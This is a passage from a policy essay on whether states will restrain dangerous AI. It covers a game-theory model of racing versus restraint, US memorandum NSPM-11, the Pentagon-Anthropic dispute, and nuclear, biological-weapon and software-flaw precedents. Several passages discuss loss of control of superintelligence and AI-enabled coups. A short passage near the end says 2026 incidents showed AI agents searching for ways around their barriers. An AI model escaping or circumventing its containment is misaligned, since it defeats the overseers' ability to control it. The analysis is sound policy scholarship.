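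Some systems would be exposed for less time than that, because some agencies will act before the deadline. If agencies replaced signatures at a steady rate, they would have finished 8% to 14% of the work when the open-weight model arrived. To finish all of it by then, they would need a delay 7 to 12 times as long as the one AISI measured.

The estimate may not hold for cryptanalysis (codebreaking). Tests of cyber skills use problems that the testers know can be solved, while a new attack on encryption requires mathematics that nobody has published. Open-weight models might take years to discover such an attack, particularly if it required a lot of computing power or help from expert mathematicians. But the delay could also be much shorter than 4 months. A rival who knows that an attack exists knows where to look, and the December cryptography warning disclosed that one exists, though it withheld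 the details. If someone leaked the method, which might fit on a few pages, an attacker would not need a model capable of discovering it.

AISI's estimate also depends on its starting date, the public release of a closed model. A developer may have used the model privately for months before that. Defenders have more time than the estimate suggests if the developer shares its findings with them during those months. A foreign intelligence service that steals the weights in the same period faces no delay.

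A government can change the repair date more easily than the lag, which depends partly on what Chinese developers choose to publish. In this example, finishing the repairs a year early would shorten the period of exposure by 12 months, while doubling the longest lag that AISI found for GLM-5.2 would shorten it by only 7. NIST has already said that it will publish a faster timetable.

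## When does self-interest lead a state to restrain itself?

A government can decide what its own agencies build and use, even though it cannot control what foreign developers publish. Governments seldom give up a useful weapon out of goodwill, but they might give up a dangerous AI capability if they expected it to harm them more than it helped.

### The case that a state will hold back

Every government claims the final say over the use of force on its territory. An AI system that nobody can control challenges that claim, even if the laboratory that made it is loyal and no foreign power is involved. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Sears's point that a threat to humanity's survival also threatens every state, because no state can survive without its people. Self-interest alone therefore gives a government reason to fear such a system.

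Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task, could threaten a government even if it obeyed its operators perfectly. If a company, a project leader or one part of the security establishment controlled it, a coup would be far easier. A ruling party that guards its monopoly on power, as the Chinese Communist Party does, has at least as much reason to fear this as an elected president does.

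Security agencies can also act quickly. They can classify research, investigate staff and rely on evidence they could never publish. Congress was still considering its bills on DNA screening in December 2026, whereas a single export control directive took Claude Fable 5 out of use in June. An agency might be able to stop a line of research it thought too dangerous just as fast.

But a government that fears an uncontrollable system will first try to control it. It has a reason to give up the system only if it thinks control may well fail and the damage would outweigh the gain. Even then it may go ahead because it expects a rival to build the same thing.

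### A model of two states

A simple model shows how these considerations interact. Two states each choose whether to proceed with a dangerous capability or to restrain themselves. A state that proceeds alone gains G, and its rival loses D by falling behind. If both proceed, neither gains an advantage. A catastrophe would cost each state L, whichever of them caused it. Its probability is p<sub>1</sub> if one state proceeds and p<sub>2</sub> if both do. On average, a state can expect these results:

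| | Rival restrains itself | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0 | −D − p<sub>1</sub>L |
| **State proceeds** | G − p<sub>1</sub>L | −p<sub>2</sub>L |

If the rival restrains itself, restraint is better only when p<sub>1</sub> × L is greater than G. If the rival proceeds, restraint is better only when (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × L is greater than D. We subtract p<sub>1</sub> because the rival is already creating that risk, so a state that holds back avoids only the extra risk it would have added.

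Suppose G and D are both 20 and L is 1,000. These numbers and the probabilities in the next table are illustrative.

| Risk if one proceeds / if both do | p<sub>1</sub> × L, compared with G = 20 | (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × L, compared with D = 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 10 | 10 | Both proceed, and each loses 20 |
| 3% / 4% | 30 | 10 | Each restrains itself only if it expects the other to |
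| 3% / 6% | 30 | 30 | Both restrain themselves |

With risks of 1% and 2%, a state that proceeds gains 10 on average if its rival holds back. If the rival proceeds, the state loses 20 on average by proceeding too and 30 by holding back. Proceeding is better either way, so both states proceed and each loses 20, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

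With risks of 3% and 4%, a state that breaks away from mutual restraint loses 10, so neither wants to be first. But if one proceeds anyway, the other loses 40 by joining in and 50 by holding back. This is a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race can both last, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If L were 1,500 instead of 1,000, that threshold would fall to about 17%.

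With risks of 3% and 6%, a state whose rival proceeds loses 50 by holding back and 60 by joining in. Each state therefore restrains itself without needing to trust the other.

A high risk does not guarantee restraint. If the risk were 30% with one state proceeding and 31% with both, each would still join a race the other had started, because holding back would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. With both proceeding, each would lose 310 on average. A government can therefore build a dangerous system that it greatly fears if it believes its rival will build one regardless.

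The model leaves out the companies that build frontier AI in the United States, which may profit from proceeding even when the country does not benefit. A government that wants restraint has to impose it on them, often while preparing for the next election. The model also leaves out secrecy. A state may proceed while claiming to hold back, or its rival may wrongly believe that it is proceeding.

The most serious difficulty is estimating the probabilities. No test can distinguish a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 3% risk, yet the choice between racing and mutual restraint can depend on that difference. Two governments may also estimate the risks differently. If one believes they are 3% and 6% and the other believes they are 1% and 2%, the first will hold back and the second will proceed.

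### How rivalry can defeat restraint

Katzke and Futerman show how a government might knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if America doesn't. If American officials consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, then for them proceeding carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% risk, so a government that cares only about its own survival will proceed.

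In this example, defeat is as bad as extinction, so D equals L in the two-state model. No state would then hold back against a rival that was proceeding, because restraint would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 100 percentage points to be worthwhile. Officials who speak of a race for national survival come close to this position, though few would say that losing to China is literally as bad as extinction.

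Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that the race is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept Aschenbrenner's assumption that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and they draw three other conclusions from it:

- **War.** Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If they could steal the work, they might not need to attack, but then the lead would disappear.
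- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Such a large advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled the system could dominate their own country, so an American project meant to defend democracy might end it.

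G and D cannot rise by themselves, because the assumption that makes winning so valuable also makes catastrophe more likely and more severe. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to be enormously powerful but only modestly dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that states need not trust each other completely. In their example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. But Katzke and Futerman chose the values to illustrate a trust dilemma. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so that preference alone does not establish which game the states are playing. The argument holds only if a government believes that developing superintelligence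 would be too dangerous even if its rival held back. A government that trusted its engineers to develop it safely would still be tempted to race.

Racing can also make development itself more dangerous, so that p<sub>2</sub> is greater than p<sub>1</sub>. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competitors would have less time for safety research, spend less on it and share less of what they learned. The least cautious developer might finish first. They cite a 2020 count of 72 projects to develop artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Not all of these projects could have built it, but a two-player model is still a large simplification.

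They are less sure that a race has begun. They write that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, and that the United States does not consistently act as though it is racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. If they are right, American officials may be reacting to a race that does not exist and giving China a reason to start one. In the 3% and 4% case, such a mistake could lead both states to race when both would otherwise have held back. However, the evidence is mostly about what China says and does in public, and a secret programme might leave little trace there.

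Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share ways of keeping AI under control, because no state benefits if its rival loses control. The two-state model suggests that better control methods could also weaken a state's reason to hold back. If they cut the risks from 3% and 4% to 1% and 2%, two states already in a race would each lose 20 on average instead of 40. But two states that had been holding back would now start to race, and each would lose 20 instead of nothing. Safety research is still worth doing, particularly if the race is under way.

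### Can self-interest justify a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed case that self-interest could lead states to pause. Dung also co-wrote this preprint, so the two papers are not entirely independent. In the model, two states choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a pausing state that wins has none. The researchers based the 15% on surveys of AI experts, which vary widely.

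The model compares the harm from losing control with the benefit of winning safely. It gives two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too as long as the harm would be at least 1.6 times the benefit. If the rival races, the ratio has to reach 8.9. The second threshold is much higher because a racing rival would beat a pausing state about 82% of the time, so pausing alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

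These thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if winning brought 30% less advantage over the loser, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the states were less certain about the technology (the researchers' second scenario). So an official who exaggerates the winner's gain or the certainty of success makes restraint look less rational than it may be.

A state that is ahead has more reason to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader should pause even if its rival races. The rival should still race after the leader pauses, because that is its best chance to catch up. If the United States is well ahead, as its advantage in chips suggests, China may be harder to persuade to pause.

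Even a ratio of 8.9 seems low for a government that expects loss of control to mean extinction, and such a government should pause whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to expect severe harm from loss of control. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the creation of safety institutes. But most of the official steps they list date from 2023 and 2024, and both Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

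The researchers acknowledge that states could choose a middle course, developing AI more slowly and spending more on safety. Their model also leaves out repeated decisions. A government that paused this year could resume next year if its rival did not follow, so a short pause would be less risky than the permanent choice in the model. Repetition also matters in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study in which adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

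### What the United States did in June 2026

American policy has not followed the advice to hold back. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), set out in full in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security duties. In it, Trump wrote that competitors were already using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

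The memorandum directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". They had 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so that security staff would no longer have weaker models than the public, and 90 days to plan for more computing power and a range for testing AI. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs them to protect models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The memorandum therefore combines speed with keeping the technology from adversaries, as Aschenbrenner's plan does, but it lacks his promise to slow down later.

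In terms of the two-state model, Trump assumes that the rival is proceeding. American restraint then makes sense only if it would reduce the total risk by enough to justify falling behind. The published memorandum contains no estimate of whether it would.

The memorandum does require agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", meaning, in the last case, that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary. It makes research on these qualities a priority and requires officials to develop standard tests. Three days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, Trump had asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. These steps could reveal a dangerous fault before anyone deploys a model. They could also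 make commanders more confident about using it, as in the Halyard example.

Critics and former officials disagree about how much the memorandum changed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because President Biden's memorandum also made commanders responsible for how they used AI. He adds in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that the rules will work only if officials respect outside checks, and he doubts that this White House does.

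The Pentagon was planning autonomous weapons before Trump returned to office. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, allows them but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before use.

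NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update that directive. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could radically change American policy, while Horowitz considered it an expected response to new technology. The order to update the directive does not show which is right, since officials could tighten or loosen the rules. But NSPM-11 requires the new version to be consistent with a policy of faster adoption.

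### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a dispute with the Pentagon, the AI company Anthropic tried to impose restraint on a state. Its contract barred the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to give up the two limits.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that usually applies to foreign threats. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic had by June filed two lawsuits accusing the government of illegal retaliation. The allegations concern how the government treated the company rather than whether its limits were wise.

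The Pentagon's position does not prove that it planned to build the weapons or carry out the surveillance that Anthropic feared. It may have objected mainly to a company deciding what the armed forces could do. A serious democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A military argument is that a commander cannot rely on a system that its supplier might switch off in wartime.

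NSPM-11 settles that second point in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. These rules give other suppliers a reason not to ask for limits like Anthropic's.

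This weakens the strongest argument for self-restraint, because a government that will not tolerate a force it cannot command may also not tolerate an AI supplier it cannot command. In this case, the wish for command led officials to remove a limit on dangerous uses. It could also lead them to remove a safeguard, since a developer that notices a fault in a deployed model may need permission to shut the model down.

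The dispute has not settled who should set the limits. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, lists the developer, the president, the courts and Congress as candidates, and wants Congress to write the main protections into law. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the law or an agency's own rules already prohibit that. Anthropic's limit would also have covered mass surveillance that government lawyers considered legal.

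Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the technology of a leading AI company. In a sense, the government had declined a capability because of the conditions attached to it, not because it was too dangerous. The break with Anthropic was not complete, since the company signed the White House Accord that September.

### Has any state declined a capability?

The clearest candidate for self-interested restraint is not letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have recently given assurances that they won't allow this. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, a broader but vaguer commitment.

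The two-state model would predict restraint in automating nuclear launch decisions. A president gains little by handing these decisions to AI, since human control already deters an attack, and a mistake could destroy the country. If a rival automated its own launches, copying it would add another source of accidents and bring little benefit. Restraint can therefore be the better choice whatever the rival does.

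Even so, Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power will keep to this limit. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could partly automate retaliation. A weaker state might want something similar, because G is much larger for a state that fears a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond.

The American commitment has also become less explicit in one respect. A framework issued with Biden's 2024 memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", and its published text does not repeat the prohibition. Other nuclear rules may still require human control, so the change is not evidence of a plan to automate launches.

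No state is publicly known to have given up, out of self-interest, the development of AI that can break into networks or design pathogens. A state may have done so secretly, because announcing it would reveal to rivals what was possible. But a rival that doesn't know about this restraint has no reason to match it, and may go on building the same capability.

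## Did security motives contain earlier dangerous technologies?

Security motives slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, ended the American biological weapons programme and led to the repair of some secret software flaws. But they rarely led a government to give up something that its armed forces or spies found useful.

### Nuclear weapons

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, some influential Americans seriously considered giving up the bomb. In March 1946, advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He opened with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*).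 This is one of the clearest macrosecuritising claims on record, because Baruch was speaking for humanity.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would have had to promise not to build a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Soviet diplomats proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later. That would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. By the end of 1946 the talks were deadlocked.

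*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Another also attributes the plan's failure to excessive secrecy, domestic politics and concerns about sovereignty. It can't have helped that the United States began a series of nuclear tests in the Pacific during the talks, 17 days after Baruch's speech.

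On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put nuclear technology under a civilian commission and made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. This policy of denial also applied to allies. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, but the act cut Britain off from further American work. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, which Britain tested in 1952.

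The secrecy also came too late to stop the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. A month earlier, the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most likely date. Secrecy may have slowed Soviet scientists somewhat, but it left American officials overconfident about their lead.

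Katzke and Futerman cite these leaks as a warning to anyone who expects a secret AI project to stay secret. Hatz describes a similar argument by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival. Ord thinks key ideas would leak even from an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. Developers who planned to do most of their safety work just before powerful AI arrives would then have very little time for it.

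Without international control or effective secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons. The United States had more than 31,000 warheads by 1967, and the world total reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Both governments improved control over their own weapons. From 1962, for example, the United States fitted its nuclear weapons in Europe with electronic locks that required a code to set them off. The locks reduced the danger of an unauthorised launch, but they also made it easier to justify keeping the weapons close to the front line.

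The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, prohibits most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The five that had tested one before 1967 are exempt and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty served the superpowers' security by restricting other countries.

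The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has done fairly well at keeping nuclear weapons from new countries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since some countries held back because they relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure. It did much less to limit the arsenals of countries that already had the bomb, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for nearly two decades after the treaty was signed. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

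### Biological weapons

The United States restrained itself much more over biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

His officials had also reviewed the weapons and found little use for them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack on the United States. Biological weapons were also cheaper than nuclear ones, so smaller countries might learn from an American programme how to threaten a superpower. In the two-state model, the gain from proceeding was small and the possible loss was large, so restraint made sense whatever the Soviet Union did, and Nixon gave up the weapons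 without waiting for a treaty.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972. According to E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons*, Article I defines the forbidden items partly by purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, for example, but not in kinds or amounts that only a weapons programme would need. To judge whether a laboratory's anthrax samples are allowed, an outsider therefore has to know why they are there, and the convention provides no inspectors to find out.

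Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded their weapons programme. In about 1973 they created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's public renunciation and thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The renunciation was real, but the Soviets couldn't check it.

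Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, calls the Soviet programme the largest biological weapons effort ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. He asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success. It probably discouraged some countries from starting programmes, and no government now openly defends having such weapons. But Nixon ended the American programme more than two years before the convention, and the convention did not end the Soviet one.

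### Software flaws

In November 2017 the White House published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which officials use to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. They must consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do, and how useful it would be for intelligence. If they keep a flaw secret, they must review that decision every year.

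This is a choice between hardening and denial, because an agency that keeps a flaw secret has to hope that nobody else finds it or steals the tool that exploits it.

EternalBlue shows what can go wrong. The tool exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, and the NSA reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. After learning that someone had stolen it, the agency reportedly warned the company, which released a repair on 14 March 2017. A month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. Two major attacks used it that year:

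- **WannaCry** began on 12 May. It encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.
- **NotPetya** began on 27 June with a poisoned update to Ukrainian accounting software. It used EternalBlue, along with other methods, to spread through company networks, where it destroyed data. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

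Denial failed, because an American weapon reached two of the states that the NSA most wanted to keep it from. Hardening came too late for many victims, who had not installed the patch even though it was available 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, they would have had years to install a patch.

The process can also work as intended. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which an attacker could have used to make malicious software look genuine. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to its first public count, including ten that it had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not publish the number it was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it decides against disclosure.

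### Sears's explanation

In his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. Its three main case studies are the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The thesis is usually dated 2023, though Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) write that he defended it in October 2022. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, an online memorial, reprints the abstract.

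In each case, Sears looked for two competing descriptions of the danger: that the technology threatens humanity, so the great powers should accept common limits, and that a rival threatens the nation, so the nation needs to get the technology first. He argues that macrosecuritisation fails when the national description prevails, because leaders then fear "the Other" more than the technology.

Three conditions influence which description prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups the government listens to, and what leaders believe. All three were visible in 1946. The American monopoly on the bomb could not last, military officers and scientists gave Truman conflicting advice, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

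Sears also compared a wider set of cases and judged that states agreed to act, at least to some extent, on biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter (in which smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the Earth) and the hole in the ozone layer. They failed on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI. Belfield would also count the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missile defences as a success.

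Some of these classifications look generous. In the Biological Weapons Convention, states agreed that biological weapons threatened humanity, but the Soviet programme makes it hard to say that the convention removed the danger.

### The case against Aschenbrenner

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Futerman, 2024) applied the thesis to Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for an American project to build superintelligence before China does. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's essay, *Situational Awareness*. He found that only one of the essay's seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three described the race with China. These counts are evidence of what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not of the essay's effect.

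Futerman's more important argument is that a government that adopts this view will find it hard to carry out the later slowdown Aschenbrenner hopes for. The project would exist because officials had accepted that national survival depended on winning. They would then have to persuade the same agencies that winning could wait, just when success seemed near.

Some historical evidence supports his view, since security establishments can believe they are in a race after it has ended or when it never began. The Manhattan Project started largely out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of that finding. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though the United States was ahead.

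Futerman also thinks that describing the problem in national terms would rule out a moratorium or a joint international project before anyone had properly considered them. The Baruch Plan talks failed partly because one side already had the bomb and the other didn't. He is more hopeful about superintelligence because nobody has it yet, so neither side would have to disarm first, though this advantage disappears once one of them is close.

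One critic argued that if states wouldn't agree to treat AI as a threat to humanity or to pause, persuading national security officials might be the best remaining option. Futerman replied that ordinary regulation and technical standards would still be safer than Aschenbrenner's plan. He had also written that a national framing was dangerous "definitionally", because Sears's definition of failure includes an inadequate response by states. Another reader objected that a definition can't prove anything about the world. Futerman accepted that he had put it badly, and that states could still act effectively when macrosecuritisation fails.

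### Does the framing matter, or only the rivalry?

The most serious objection to Sears is that he may have mistaken an effect of rivalry for an effect of language. In his abstract, he calls great-power consensus or rivalry "the central dynamic". Two governments that fear each other will talk about national survival and refuse to disarm. If rivalry causes both, persuading their leaders to talk about humanity instead would not get them to disarm.

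The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals throughout the period from 1946 to 1972, yet they failed to agree on atomic energy and later agreed on proliferation and biological weapons. The mere existence of a rivalry therefore can't explain why they reached agreement in some cases and not in others.

But the difference doesn't show that framing was the cause either. By 1968 the balance of power was steadier, and both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. By 1969 American officials had decided that germ weapons were of little use. Someone considering only national interest would have predicted both agreements, however leaders framed them. The Soviet Union also broke the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the treaty's preamble says that members are acting "for the sake of all mankind".

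Futerman replied to sceptical readers that a national framing is not inevitable and prevails only through a "struggle of narratives", which experts can influence. This shows at most that the framing can vary. For the thesis to hold, the framing would also have to change what governments do when their interests stay the same.

Treating a technology as a matter of national security could plausibly prolong a rivalry that this framing did not cause. It moves decisions into secret committees, where scientists who favour cooperation may have no seat. Something like this happened to the scientists who wanted international control after the war. Secrecy also damages an organisation's ability to think through its choices, according to one of the works in Hatz's review. With so few historical cases, nobody can say how large the effect on rivalry is.

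Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, blame more than framing and rivalry. They argue that the system of sovereign states assumes history will continue indefinitely. A warning that humanity may end challenges that assumption, so policymakers tend to treat the danger as something the world can live with forever. They find this pattern in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks between 1987 and 1992. If they are right, even friendly great powers might struggle to act.

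*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears's work, stresses timing. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that people disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when it would have been easiest to give them up. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb. Leaders also have little reason to remove a danger that is small in any one year. Suppose nuclear deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president who serves for eight years faces a risk of about 8%, and may think that acceptable in return for fewer major wars. The risk over a century is about 63%, but most of it falls after that president has left office.

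The author thinks AI may follow the same pattern. Each new model could bring large profits and add only a small risk of disaster, so a company or government might always be tempted to build one more. This could happen without a hostile rival, although a rival would make it harder to stop.

Speaking for humanity can also serve national interests. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security*, a response to an earlier article by Sears, that measures taken in humanity's name could become tools of a global security elite and the most powerful states. Soviet officials suspected the Baruch Plan of being such a tool. An American or Chinese proposal to protect humanity from AI could meet the same suspicion, particularly if it left the proposing country with the best models.

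### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. The Baruch Plan is a warning against asking rivals to accept permanent inferiority, and that warning applies to computer chips as well as uranium. But some differences between the technologies affect which forms of containment are possible.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and owned everything needed to make them. Most frontier AI is built by private companies with their own investors and customers. Truman controlled the laboratories when he wanted to keep nuclear weapons work secret, but a president who wants to limit AI has to give orders to companies, bargain with them or take them over. A company may also want stricter limits than the government does, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

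AI models are also far easier to copy than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945 but needed four more years to test its own, because it had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. According to one study in Hatz's review, the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. A stolen model is closer to EternalBlue than to a bomb in how easily it can be copied. A state can delay the first copy but, as with encryption in the 1990s, can do little to stop later ones.

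Denying access to AI is more expensive than denying access to plutonium, because very many businesses use AI and most never need plutonium. Nuclear regulators can also separate peaceful material from military material to some extent. The uranium in ordinary power reactor fuel is usually less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. AI models can't be separated this way, because the same weights can be used to repair a hospital's network or attack it.

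Hatz also notes that there is no agreement about the danger of AI like the one that followed Hiroshima. The control incidents of 2026 alarmed officials, but none resembled the destruction of a city. Radical proposals briefly got a hearing after 1945. For AI, that may therefore not happen until after a much worse event.

Those incidents also showed that an AI agent, unlike any earlier weapon, can look for a way around its barriers. A nuclear bomb can explode by accident, but its lock only has to stop unauthorised people, whereas the barriers around an AI agent also have to stop the agent itself.

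One reason Nixon gave for renouncing biological weapons was that a contagious disease can spread beyond its target and return to the country that released it. An AI system that escapes its operator's control poses a somewhat similar danger, which could be a reason to renounce some kinds of AI. But Nixon's generals hardly valued the weapons he gave up, while the Pentagon expects AI to bring it "decisive military superiority".

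## Can rival states bound each other's AI capabilities?

If a government will not limit its own AI, a rival can threaten to wreck its projects or negotiate limits that bind both sides. Strategists have worked out the threat in detail, but no government is publicly known to have adopted it. The United States and China have begun to negotiate, but their agreements so far concern warnings and the use of AI in war, and do not limit what either country may build.

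### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for such threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Like Aschenbrenner, they assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, even one with nuclear weapons. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, both because they could not rely on a promise never to dominate them and because they would also suffer if the state lost control of the system.

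The danger would become acute in an "intelligence recursion", when thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months might then become overwhelming. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that a worried rival could climb:

- **Espionage:** spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
- **Covert sabotage:** insiders or hackers quietly damage the training process or the equipment.
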